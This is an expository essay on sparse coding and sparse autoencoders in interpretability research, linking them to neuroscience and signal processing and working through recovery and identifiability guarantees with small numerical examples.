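# Lessons for neural network interpretability from sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing

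## What is sparse coding, and how did interpretability come to use it?

Sparse coding describes each item in a dataset as a sum of a few components chosen from a large shared set. The items may be patches of photographs, stretches of sound or the internal activity of a neural network. Neuroscientists adopted the idea in the 1990s as a theory of what cells in the visual cortex do, and signal processing engineers worked on much the same mathematics to compress, clean and reconstruct signals. Since 2022 it has also become a main tool of interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals how it produces its answers. The version used in interpretability is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

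Interpretability researchers turned to sparse coding because single neurons proved to be poor units of explanation. A language model represents each piece of text as a long vector of numbers, its activations, and a single entry often does not stand for one recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If meaningful components exist but do not match individual neurons, researchers have to look for them as directions in the space of activations, without knowing beforehand how many there are or where they point. Vision scientists and engineers had worked on that problem for decades and knew a good deal about when the search succeeds and when it fails. How far their results apply to language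 models depends on how similar the settings are.

### A few atoms from a large dictionary

Let x be a data vector with m entries. A dictionary D is a matrix whose n columns, the atoms, are vectors of the same size as x. Sparse coding rests on the model

x ≈ Dz = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zn·dn,

in which most of the coefficients z1, …, zn are zero. The vector z is the sparse code of x, and the atoms with non-zero coefficients form its support. All the data share one dictionary, while each data vector has its own code.

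Usually n is larger than m, and the dictionary is then overcomplete. That leaves room for many specialised atoms, at a price: the equation x = Dz no longer has a single solution. When D has more columns than rows, some non-zero vectors v satisfy Dv = 0, and if z reproduces x then so does z + tv for every number t. Three atoms in the plane are enough to see it:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1), d3 = (0.6, 0.8).

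All three have length 1, and d3 equals 0.6·d1 + 0.8·d2. The data vector x = (0.6, 0.8) therefore has the code (0, 0, 1), which uses only d3, and the code (0.6, 0.8, 0), which uses d1 and d2. More generally, (0.6t, 0.8t, 1 − t) is a code for x for any t, so x alone doesn't determine the code. Preferring the sparsest code selects t = 0, the only value that leaves a single non-zero coefficient.

The number of non-zero coefficients in a code, called its L0, is hard to minimise. The exact problem is NP-hard, so it has no efficient general solution unless P equals NP, and gradient descent doesn't help because the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual substitute is the L1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In the example, the L1 norm is 1 + 0.4t between t = 0 and t = 1 and rises faster outside that range, so its minimum is at t = 0, the one-atom code. Minimising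 the sum of squares would not give a sparse code here, because the minimum is at t = 0.5, where the code is (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) and every atom is active.

Minimizing the L1 norm does not always recover the code that generated the data. Whether it does depends on how many atoms are active and how similar the atoms are. The coherence of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its atoms. This dictionary has a high coherence of 0.8, the similarity between d2 and d3.

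So far D was given. In most applications nobody knows it, and one has to estimate the dictionary and the codes together. The standard objective is to choose both so as to minimise

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, summed over all data vectors, with every atom of length 1.

The first term measures the reconstruction error, the second penalizes the L1 norm of the coefficients, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Without the condition on the atoms' length, the penalty could be reduced without making the coefficients any sparser. For example, multiplying every atom by ten and dividing every coefficient by ten leaves Dz unchanged but cuts the L1 norm to a tenth.

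The classical way to minimise this expression is to alternate between updating the codes and updating D. With D fixed, finding the code of each x is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global one, and an iterative algorithm can solve it to any accuracy. With the codes fixed, improving D is close to ordinary least squares. The algorithm adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining errors, then rescales them to length 1. Each step is easy, but the joint problem is not convex, so the result can depend on the starting point.

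### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE keeps the objective and changes the way of reaching it. In the form that Bricken and colleagues trained,

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Dz + b,

where x̂ is the reconstruction, W is the encoder matrix, b and c are vectors of constants, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, as before. Each hidden unit, with its row of W and its atom in D, is a latent. Many papers call latents "features", but that word also names whatever the studied network itself represents, and Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, list the ambiguity among the weak points of the field. A feature in the second sense may exist without any latent that matches it, and a latent may match no feature.

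SAEs differ most from classical sparse coding in their encoder. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every data vector (per-input inference). An SAE uses one encoder for all of them (amortised inference), computing each code with a matrix multiplication and a threshold. This saves a lot of computation when the data are language model activations, but the resulting code is not guaranteed to minimise the objective for the given D.

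The ReLU also makes the codes non-negative, whereas classical codes can usually take either sign. With the three atoms above, a signed code can represent the point (−1, 0) as −1·d1, but a non-negative code cannot represent it because none of the atoms points left. An SAE therefore needs separate latents for a direction and its opposite.

Finally, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and dictionary together rather than alternately, using very large numbers of activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms. Later designs, including TopK and JumpReLU, replace the L1 penalty with other ways of keeping codes sparse.

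### Two older lines

In neuroscience, sparse coding began as a claim about efficiency. Horace Barlow argued in 1961 that the senses recode their input to remove redundancy, and David Field proposed in 1994 that a good visual code would have only a few cells responding to any one image. Bruno Olshausen and Field expressed this proposal as an objective of the kind given above, and in 1996 they showed that minimising it on photographs of natural scenes yields atoms resembling the receptive fields of cells in the primary visual cortex. Their 1997 paper covered overcomplete dictionaries.

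Engineers started with dictionaries they had designed themselves and needed ways to find good codes. Matching pursuit (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) builds a code one atom at a time, each time adding the atom that best fits what remains of the signal. Basis pursuit (Chen and colleagues, 1998) looks for the code with the smallest L1 norm among all codes that reproduce the signal exactly. K-SVD (Aharon and colleagues, 2006) also learns the dictionary, using the alternation described above but updating the atoms one by one together with their coefficients. Compressed sensing, which dates from the same year, addresses a different problem. An engineer chooses the measurement matrix, and the theory establishes when a sparse vector can be recovered from far fewer linear measurements than it has entries.

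*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), derives the SAE from both lines of work. Greenspan and colleagues describe interpretability as importing compressed sensing "along with its workhorse, dictionary learning". This wording blurs the difference between the two, which matters for the theory because the guarantees of compressed sensing assume a known matrix, and interpretability researchers don't have one.

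*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that interpretability also reversed the role of neurons when it borrowed sparse coding. In vision science, x is the image and z is the activity of neurons, so researchers can compare z with recordings from real cells. In interpretability, x is the activity of neurons and z is a hypothetical layer behind it that nobody can record, so researchers lack this check.

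### From word vectors to language models

The first networks that researchers tried to interpret with sparse coding were small word-embedding models. A word embedding assigns each word a vector based on the words that appear near it in text, and the individual entries of these vectors rarely mean anything. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to make them more interpretable. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues computed non-negative sparse codes and tested them with the word intrusion task, in which people see the top words of one dimension plus a word that doesn't belong, and try to pick it out. Precision was 92%, compared with 46% for a standard dense method. The sparse codes were about as good as the dense ones at predicting human behaviour and brain scans, so the gain was in interpretability. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues raised accuracy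 on a similar test from 57% to 71%. Subramanian and colleagues trained a k-sparse autoencoder on word embeddings in 2017, five years before sparse autoencoders were used in mechanistic interpretability.

In work published in 2018, Arora and colleagues proposed a theory that the vector of a word with several senses is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses. They used sparse coding to find a common set of "atoms of discourse" from which such sums are built. In 2021 Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, who had earlier used sparse coding to model the visual cortex, applied dictionary learning to all the layers of the language model BERT at once.

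Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, then supplied the vocabulary now used in this work. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, which they divide into two claims. The first, decomposability, is that a network's activations can be described in terms of features that make sense independently of one another. The second, linearity, is that each feature has a fixed direction in activation space, so features present with strengths a1, a2, … along directions w1, w2, … give the activation vector a1·w1 + a2·w2 + …. The features can be complicated functions of the text, because only the step from features to activations has to be linear. This sum has the same form as Dz, with the network's feature directions as the atoms.

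In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal and the features interfere with one another. Suppose a layer of two neurons stored three features along directions d1, d2 and d3. When only the third is active, with strength 1, projecting the activations onto the three directions gives 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the two absent features look partly present. This interference is tolerable in real networks because the number of almost orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and because features that are rarely active are rarely active at the same time.

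To find out whether training produces such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues generated vectors f of synthetic features, each zero most of the time, and trained a small network to squeeze them through a narrow layer and restore them:

h = Wf, f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, the cosine similarity is about 0.31 between neighbouring directions and about −0.81 between the others. The ReLU removes the negative interference, and a slightly negative b can offset some of the positive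 interference. Without the ReLU, the network represented only the most important features at every level of sparsity.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes recovering features from a network that already has superposition as "a relatively standard sparse coding (or dictionary learning) problem". The September 2022 text already describes superposition as very close to compressed sensing. The web version, later revised, also cites Olshausen's early work, K-SVD, an older alternating algorithm called MOD and a textbook by Michael Elad, and it thanks Trenton Bricken and another colleague for pointing out related work the team had missed. It names Arora and colleagues as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that the team knew of. Klindt and colleagues cite an earlier definition of superposition, given by Paul Smolensky in 1990, in which the representation of "A and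 B" is the sum of the representations of A and of B. This is closer to what Elhage and colleagues call linearity and does not involve having more features than dimensions.

### The first sparse autoencoders on language models

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, took up the suggestion within months. They made artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, and trained an SAE on them. The atoms it learned nearly matched the true directions, as long as λ was within a certain range. They wrote that this toy result came "to our slight surprise", although they cited Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and signal-processing papers from 2001 and 2003. Their results on the activations of a small language model were inconclusive. For theoretical support they cited a proof about L1 minimisation in a textbook by Wright and Ma.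 The proof assumes a known matrix, so it covers the search for codes but not whether an autoencoder will learn the right dictionary. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the toy result and mentions that Bricken had done so at Anthropic.

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 applied the method to real models. In one of them, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million activation vectors from two small Pythia models. They made the encoder matrix the transpose of the dictionary (tied weights) because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that defines it. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent and then predict the latent's activity from the description. By this measure, the latents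 were easier to interpret than neurons or the results of older matrix methods, though the advantage shrank in the later layers and was minimal in the last.

Cunningham and colleagues called their task equivalent to sparse dictionary learning and cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 and 2004 papers, a 2006 algorithm paper by Lee and colleagues, and work by Wright and Ma and by Yun and colleagues. Their reference list omits the word-embedding studies by Murphy, Faruqui, Subramanian and Arora, which were among the closest precedents for applying sparse dictionary learning to language. It also omits matching pursuit, basis pursuit and K-SVD. They wrote that only a limited number of earlier works had learned such dictionaries in pre-trained models, which is fair for language models but leaves out a decade of results on word vectors.

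A month later, Bricken and colleagues described their decomposition as "mathematically identical to the classic problem of dictionary learning". They had tried several classical algorithms before settling on the SAE, which they call a weak method, and they reported that the standard ones had serious trouble with overfitting. They said they chose the SAE partly for scale and partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features from the activations that the network cannot access. An SAE's encoder applies a linear map and a simple non-linearity, much as a layer of a language model does.

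The argument from scale is solid. The argument from strength is plausible, but Bricken and colleagues supported it by noting that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, while practical algorithms solve an L1 problem that is not. The argument also assumes that only what a single layer can extract matters, though a network has many layers in which to disentangle a feature. Experiments can test whether a stronger inference method finds spurious features or just more accurate codes, but the choice of a weak encoder did not settle this.

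### How secure the assumptions are

An SAE assumes the linear representation hypothesis and also that few features are active at a time. The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A linear readout failed to recover the colour of the piece on each square, while a non-linear one succeeded, which looked like a counterexample. Chris Olah suggested that the network might be using other features, linearly represented. Neel Nanda then found that it encodes each square as "mine" or "the opponent's" instead of black or white, and that a linear readout recovers this. The hypothesis survived a test it could have failed, but the result depended on what counted as a feature, and the hypothesis would be hard to refute if it could always be rescued by choosing different features.

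Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which linear features best represent all concepts, from a weak version, in which they represent some. Linear readouts succeed, and adding a direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour. Both findings support the weak version. Barez and colleagues list several studies of nonlinear representations as evidence against the strong version, and they conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings.

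Superposition in large language models is also still a hypothesis. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but these may have other causes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally likely features that never occur together, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network can predict that feature's next word perfectly, but the other three words are equally likely when the neuron is off. The average loss is ¾·ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, two words are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training to predict the next word therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary learning can also yield interpretable latents without superposition, so finding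 them does not confirm that the network uses it.

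## When can a sparse code be recovered from a known dictionary?

Suppose a language model holds sparse features in superposition, and a researcher already knows its dictionary D exactly. An activation vector x = Dz still has infinitely many codes. Signal processing theory gives conditions under which z is the only sparse one, and further conditions under which a fast algorithm will find it. Interpretability researchers must also learn D, which is harder, so they cannot expect to do better than these results allow.

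### When there is only one sparse code

The spark of a dictionary D is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2k, no vector has two different codes with k or fewer active atoms. To prove this, suppose that two different codes z and z′ each have at most k non-zero coefficients and that Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has between 1 and 2k non-zero coefficients. The corresponding atoms are linearly dependent, which contradicts the assumption that the spark exceeds 2k.

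Any two of the three atoms from the previous section, d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), are linearly independent, but all three together are dependent because they lie in a plane. The spark is therefore 3, and only codes with a single active atom are sure to be unique. For example, the point (1, 1) equals both d1 + d2 and 0.25·d1 + 1.25·d3. Both codes have k = 2 active atoms, so we can't choose between them by sparsity alone.

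Spark can be much larger than this. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that a matrix with m rows of independent Gaussian entries has spark m + 1 with probability 1, the highest value possible. With such a dictionary in 768 dimensions, every code with up to 384 active atoms would be unique. But computing the spark of a given dictionary means searching through subsets of atoms, which is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code directly. Proving that a code is unique also does not provide a way to find it.

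### Coherence and L1 minimisation

Coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity μ between two atoms, is easy to compute and gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose that some combination of p atoms, all with non-zero coefficients, adds up to zero. Take the atom whose coefficient c is largest in absolute value, and form the inner product of that atom with the whole sum. Its own term contributes |c|. The other p − 1 terms must cancel this, and each contributes at most μ|c|, so (p − 1)μ is at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code is certain to be the sparsest if its number of active atoms satisfies

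k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

David Donoho and Xiaoming Huo proved this in 2001 for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases. In 2003, Donoho and Michael Elad, and separately Rémi Gribonval and Morten Nielsen, extended it to all dictionaries.

Minimising the L1 norm recovers the code under the same bound. Let z have k active atoms, and let z + v be a different code for the same signal, so that Dv = 0. By much the same argument as before, no entry of v can make up more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of its L1 norm. Adding v to z can lower the L1 norm only through the k active entries, and any nonzero entries of v elsewhere raise it. The code z + v therefore has a larger L1 norm than z whenever the k active entries account for less than half of v's L1 norm. This is guaranteed if kμ/(1 + μ) is below one half, which is the coherence bound.

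In the three-atom example, μ is 0.8 and the bound is 1.125, so recovery is guaranteed only for k = 1. The vectors with Dv = 0 are the multiples of (−0.6, −0.8, 1), whose L1 norm is 2.4. The entries for d1 and d2 contribute 1.4 of that, more than half, so L1 minimisation fails to recover the code d1 + d2 from the point (1, 1). That code has an L1 norm of 2, and the method instead returns 0.25·d1 + 1.25·d3, which has a norm of 1.5. If a network had produced this activation by adding features d1 and d2, the method would return d1 and d3. Requiring non-negative coefficients, as a sparse autoencoder does, would not help, because both codes are already non-negative.

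*Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) gives a sharper condition that applies to one support at a time. Each atom outside the support has a closest approximation that combines atoms in the support. If the absolute values of the coefficients in that combination add up to less than 1 for every outside atom, L1 minimisation recovers every code on that support. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a version of matching pursuit that refits all the coefficients after each new atom, also recovers them under this condition. For the support {d1, d2}, the only outside atom is d3 = 0.6·d1 + 0.8·d2, and the total is 1.4, so the condition fails. Replacing 0.6·d1 + 0.8·d2 with one unit of d3 lowers the sum of absolute coefficients from 1.4 to 1, which is why L1 minimisation makes the exchange. Matching pursuit wrongly picks d3 first, because the inner products of (1, 1) with d1, d2 and d3 are 1, 1 and 1.4.

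Some codes on a support can still be recovered when the condition fails. For example, the point (1, −1) equals d1 − d2, and L1 minimisation recovers that code because adding d3 with either sign increases the sum of the absolute coefficients. Tropp proved that when the condition fails and all k-atom codes are unique, orthogonal matching pursuit fails to recover at least one signal on the support. This result concerns the worst signal on a given support. The coherence bound is stricter because it also assumes the worst support and treats every pair of atoms as if it were as similar as the most similar pair.

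One of Tropp's examples shows how much this last simplification can weaken the guarantee. In an infinite family of atoms whose similarities fall off with distance as 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and so on, the coherence is 0.2, and the bound guarantees recovery only for up to two active atoms. Adding up the actual similarities between one atom and many others, instead of assuming that they all equal the largest, gives a total below one half however many atoms are active, so both algorithms recover any finite combination.

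### The bound at the size of a sparse autoencoder

An overcomplete dictionary cannot have arbitrarily low coherence. The Welch bound states that n atoms in m dimensions have

μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

A dictionary of 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, has a coherence of at least about 0.036 (the Welch bound), so the guarantee can reach k = 14 at most. A dictionary attains this bound only if all pairs of atoms are equally similar. Among 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, the most similar pair has a cosine of about 0.21, and the guarantee stops at k = 2. Sparse autoencoders for language models usually have between a few dozen and a few hundred active latents per token, which is too many for the coherence guarantee to cover.

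Trained dictionaries may be more coherent than random ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs with ReLU or TopK activations often learn pairs of nearly opposite atoms, because their coefficients cannot be negative. Such a pair has an absolute similarity close to 1, which reduces the guarantee to a single active atom. The paper rightly counts this among the obstacles to applying the classical theory as it stands. However, the pairs may harm recovery less than their coherence suggests, because coherence ignores sign and so counts d and −d as duplicates, even though a non-negative code cannot use one in place of the other. Adding the same positive amount to both coefficients of an exactly opposite pair leaves Dz unchanged and raises the L1 norm, so L1 minimisation avoids it.

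The general guarantee cannot grow faster than √m, because μ is at least about 1/√m for heavily overcomplete dictionaries. More careful proofs would not remove this limit, as the standard example in *The Sparsity Gap* (Tropp, 2010) shows. Its dictionary consists of m single spikes and m sinusoids, with m a perfect square. A train of √m evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of exactly √m sinusoids, so one signal has two completely different codes of the same size. Any guarantee that covers every signal over this dictionary must be limited to codes with fewer than √m nonzero coefficients.

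### Why typical codes are easier

The spike train is a rare coincidence in which the subspace spanned by the spikes intersects the one spanned by the sinusoids. Such an intersection doesn't matter for a signal with randomly drawn coefficients, because the signal has zero probability of lying in it unless the second subspace contains all of the first. Tropp used this to prove that if the support is also random, the code is almost always the unique sparsest one up to a size proportional to m/log n, for dictionaries that are only mildly incoherent and spread their atoms evenly.

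He also showed that if a dictionary in m dimensions has coherence of at most 1/√m, and a signal's true code has at most m/3 randomly weighted atoms, then any other code of the same size for that signal must share at least half of those atoms. In 768 dimensions, this covers codes with up to 256 active atoms, compared with 14 under the worst-case guarantee. The result still requires a dictionary with coherence close to the Welch bound, and it doesn't show whether an algorithm will find the true code.

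Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, measured when L1 minimisation stops recovering sparse vectors. They generated random matrices and random sparse vectors, solved millions of linear programs and recorded how often the solution matched the original vector. As the number of active entries grows, recovery abruptly starts to fail. The location of this phase transition agrees with a formula derived for Gaussian matrices from the geometry of random polytopes, and it was almost the same for several other types of random matrix. Small discrepancies shrank as the problems grew. Non-negative vectors follow a separate curve and can be recovered with more active entries.

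With 24,576 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the transition predicted by the Gaussian formulas is at roughly 105 active atoms for signed codes and 125 for non-negative ones. These figures are well within the range that sparse autoencoders use, so in theory L1 minimisation can reliably recover codes at the sparsity levels below the transition but not above it. Both figures assume exact sparsity, no noise, and atoms that behave like random directions.

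Compressed sensing gets past √m in another way. It keeps the demand that every sparse vector be recoverable, and makes the matrix random. Its central condition is the restricted isometry property (RIP): for some δ below 1,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every z with at most s non-zero entries.

If this holds for s = 2k, two different k-sparse codes can't produce the same x, because their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and D cannot map it to zero. In the three-atom example, δ is 0.8 for s = 2, but no δ below 1 works for s = 3, so uniqueness is again guaranteed only for k = 1. When δ is small enough, L1 minimisation also finds the code. Random Gaussian matrices, suitably scaled, satisfy the condition with high probability once the number of dimensions reaches a constant times k·log(n/k). Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, Donoho and others established this in the mid-2000s, and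 interpretability papers that cite compressed sensing most often refer to this result. Klindt and colleagues, for instance, use it as the second of three steps in their argument that sparse coding can recover the features of a neural network.

### Storing a feature and reading it out

The k·log(n/k) count holds when the decoder can solve an optimisation problem for each input, but a layer of a language model has only a linear map and a simple non-linearity. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that earlier work had tended to merge. Linear representation means that x = Dz. Linear accessibility means that each feature i also has a probe, a vector b_i whose inner product with x is within some tolerance ε of z_i. "Toy Models of Superposition" had presented the second as a consequence of the first.

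For a fixed tolerance, Garg and colleagues proved that linear access to n features, k of them active at once, requires at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(n/k) dimensions, and that on the order of k²·log n is enough. Both bounds hold for the worst k-sparse input. As in compressed sensing, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but here the number of dimensions needed grows almost quadratically with k.

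The reason is that the probe for feature i returns z_i plus interference from every other active feature, equal to that feature's strength times the inner product of b_i with its direction. In the worst case k of these contributions have the same sign, so each must be smaller than about ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions have similarities of about 1/√m, apart from logarithmic factors, so m has to grow like k²/ε². The harder half of the proof shows that no other choice of directions and probes avoids this growth. Garg and colleagues also show that for features that are either on or off, adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't improve the rate, because if a threshold on b_i·x can't separate the inputs that contain a feature from those that don't, a threshold on an increasing function of b_i·x can't either. The encoder of an SAE is a set of such probes, and a later section discusses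 the practical consequences.

A feature's probe can point in a different direction from the feature itself. With only d1 and d3 in the dictionary, the probe (1, −0.75) returns exactly the coefficient of d1, because its inner product with d3 is zero. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which every probe is almost orthogonal to its feature, yet all n features can still be read out accurately. This weakens Cunningham and colleagues' argument for tied weights, which relies on the two directions nearly coinciding. However, the two directions must agree if all probes and features are required to have length close to 1.

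In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the gap between linear and non-linear recovery with a million features, 100 of them active. They estimate that non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, and note that a typical hidden size of 4,096 lies in between. These figures are k·log(n/k) and (k²/log k)·log(n/k), with natural logarithms and the unknown constants set to 1. A constant of 5 in the first formula would raise the non-linear figure above 4,096, and a constant of 0.2 in the second would lower the linear figure below it.

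The first figure is fairly reliable: for random atoms and random supports, the Gaussian phase-transition formula gives about 1,300 dimensions. The second is much less reliable. The lower bound for features with values between −1 and 1 applies only if the allowed error ε exceeds √5·k^(3/2)/√n, which is about 2.2 here, and a probe that always returns zero already meets that tolerance because it is never off by more than 1. A companion theorem for on-or-off features has a weaker condition, k < √n, which these numbers meet, but its constant is unknown too. The random construction that proves the upper bound would need about 2.2 million dimensions to keep every reading within 0.5, which is more than one dimension per feature. The quadratic growth is therefore proven, but it is still unknown whether 4,096 dimensions are too few for a real model.

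Models may not need the worst-case guarantee. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues with up to 10,000 equally important features and varied its width. Narrow networks gave some features directions and dropped others, even though all the features had the same statistics. The width at which every feature got a direction grew as k·log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the average number active. This is the compressed sensing rate, even though the network reads out its features with a linear map, a bias and a ReLU.

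The two results are compatible because training minimises the average squared error. Interference from k active features usually has mixed signs and partly cancels, so it is about √(k/m) instead of k/√m and stays moderate when m is only a few times k. At the critical width, the typical error is still about as large as the error from leaving the feature out, and it falls as the width increases further. A model can therefore hold far more features than Garg and colleagues' bound would suggest if imprecise readings and occasional large mistakes are acceptable. An interpretability method that reads features the same way makes the same mistakes.

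### Where activations depart from the theory

Engineers pick their measurement matrices at random because random matrices have good guarantees, but a language model's feature directions are learned in training. The toy experiments of Guo and colleagues suggest that training can spread directions about as evenly as chance would, and their analysis, which sets the average squared similarity between directions at the Welch minimum, predicts the trained networks' behaviour well. But the features in these experiments are independent of one another, unlike features of text. If a model gives related features similar directions, its dictionary will contain clusters of atoms that are hard to tell apart.

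Related features also tend to be active together, whereas the average-case results assume a random support, in which two similar atoms rarely appear in the same code. A passage about contract law, for example, may activate dozens of legal features at once. If their directions are similar, the supports that occur in practice are among those that are hard to recover, and the figure of 105 to 125 active atoms is too high.

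Activations are also not exactly sparse. Tropp observes that vectors with an exact code of fewer than m atoms form a set of measure zero, so a vector drawn from any continuous distribution has no such code. The theory also covers approximations, but with weaker guarantees. If k is at most 1/(3μ), orthogonal matching pursuit produces a k-atom approximation whose error is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest possible. For 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions, this condition allows at most nine active atoms, and with nine the error can be up to 7.4 times the smallest possible. An approximation can meet this error bound and still use the wrong atoms.

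*Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) reports that finding sparse representations from noisy data is unstable in general, but that recovery is stable when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. In engineering, the noise is often measurement error unrelated to the signal. In a model's activations, the part a dictionary fails to explain may instead be weak features, features missing from the dictionary, or nonlinear structure. This remainder can align with particular atoms and activate them repeatedly, and averaging over more data will not remove it.

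A researcher also can't simply test whether a given dictionary is good enough for recovery. Coherence takes one pass over all pairs of atoms, but it is too pessimistic to be useful at these sizes. RIP would be informative, but checking it in full for codes with just 14 active atoms means examining every set of 28 atoms, and a dictionary of 24,576 atoms has about 10⁹³ such sets. Nelson and colleagues therefore test the condition only on combinations of atoms that occur in observed codes, which makes it measurable but limits the guarantee to data like those already seen.

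## When do the data fix the dictionary, and do repeated trainings agree?

The guarantees above assume the dictionary is known, but interpretability researchers have only the activations. They also need to know whether a different dictionary could explain the same activations just as sparsely. Reordering the atoms or flipping their signs, with matching changes to the coefficients, leaves Dz unchanged, so some ambiguity always remains. If there is no other ambiguity, the dictionary is identifiable, and a perfect search would find the true atoms. Real training is imperfect, so a researcher can fail either because several dictionaries fit the data equally well or because training stops at a poor one.

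### How overlapping supports reveal the atoms

Suppose that a dictionary has n atoms, no two of them parallel, and that every data vector is a multiple of a single atom. The data then lie on n lines through the origin, and one nonzero point from each line is enough to determine the direction of every atom. Any other dictionary of n atoms that represents each data vector with a single atom must have exactly one atom along each line.

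When each sample has two active atoms, the data lie on planes, and the atoms lie where these planes intersect. For example, the plane spanned by d1 and d2 meets the plane spanned by d1 and d3 in a line along d1. A single plane isn't enough to identify its two atoms, because any two non-parallel vectors in it span it. With k active atoms, the data lie on k-dimensional subspaces, and the atoms again lie where these subspaces intersect.

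Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, formalised this picture as a theorem. It requires a dictionary with a spark above 2k, so that no vector has two k-sparse codes, and at least k + 1 data vectors for every possible set of k atoms. It also assumes that k + 1 data vectors lie in a common k-dimensional subspace only if they share a support, which makes the subspaces recognisable. The proof imposes the same conditions on any alternative dictionary, so it does not rule out one that violates them and still fits the data. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a version in which the alternative dictionary only has to reproduce the data with k-sparse codes.

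Their main step is a pigeonhole argument. Let C be the number of possible supports, and take k·C data vectors that share one support in the true dictionary. A rival dictionary may code these vectors with different supports, but since there are only C supports, at least k of the vectors must share one. Those k vectors span the original subspace, so the k rival atoms in their shared support must span it too. Repeating this for every support and intersecting the subspaces shows that the rival's atoms must match the true ones.

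Uniqueness thus requires that different sparse combinations of the dictionary's atoms give different signals, and that the supports vary enough to separate each atom from the others. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) expresses the second requirement as the singleton intersection property, which means that the supports containing a given atom have no other atom in common.

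Two features that always occur together violate this property. Suppose the features d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (0, 1) always appear together, with strengths a and b. The data vector (a, b) is also the sum of (a + b)/√2 times the atom (1, 1)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 times the atom (1, −1)/√2. Both descriptions use two atoms, so sparsity does not distinguish them, however much data there is. If a model had one feature for the Korean language and another for the Korean alphabet, and every text contained both or neither, sparse coding could find the plane the two features span but not their directions within it.

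Requiring codes to be non-negative rules out some dictionaries but can leave more than one. With two features, any pair of atoms whose non-negative combinations cover the data will fit, including a pair with a slightly wider angle between them than the true pair. An L1 penalty favours the narrowest pair that still covers the data, which is the true pair only if each feature sometimes appears with almost none of the other.

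### How much data the theorems require

For data vectors drawn at random, Hillar and Sommer's guarantee requires k + 1 from each possible support. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time (k = 40), on 512 million data vectors. SAEs of that size have about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports, so the guarantee would require about 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ data vectors. If supports were random, hardly any would occur even twice in a dataset of 512 million.

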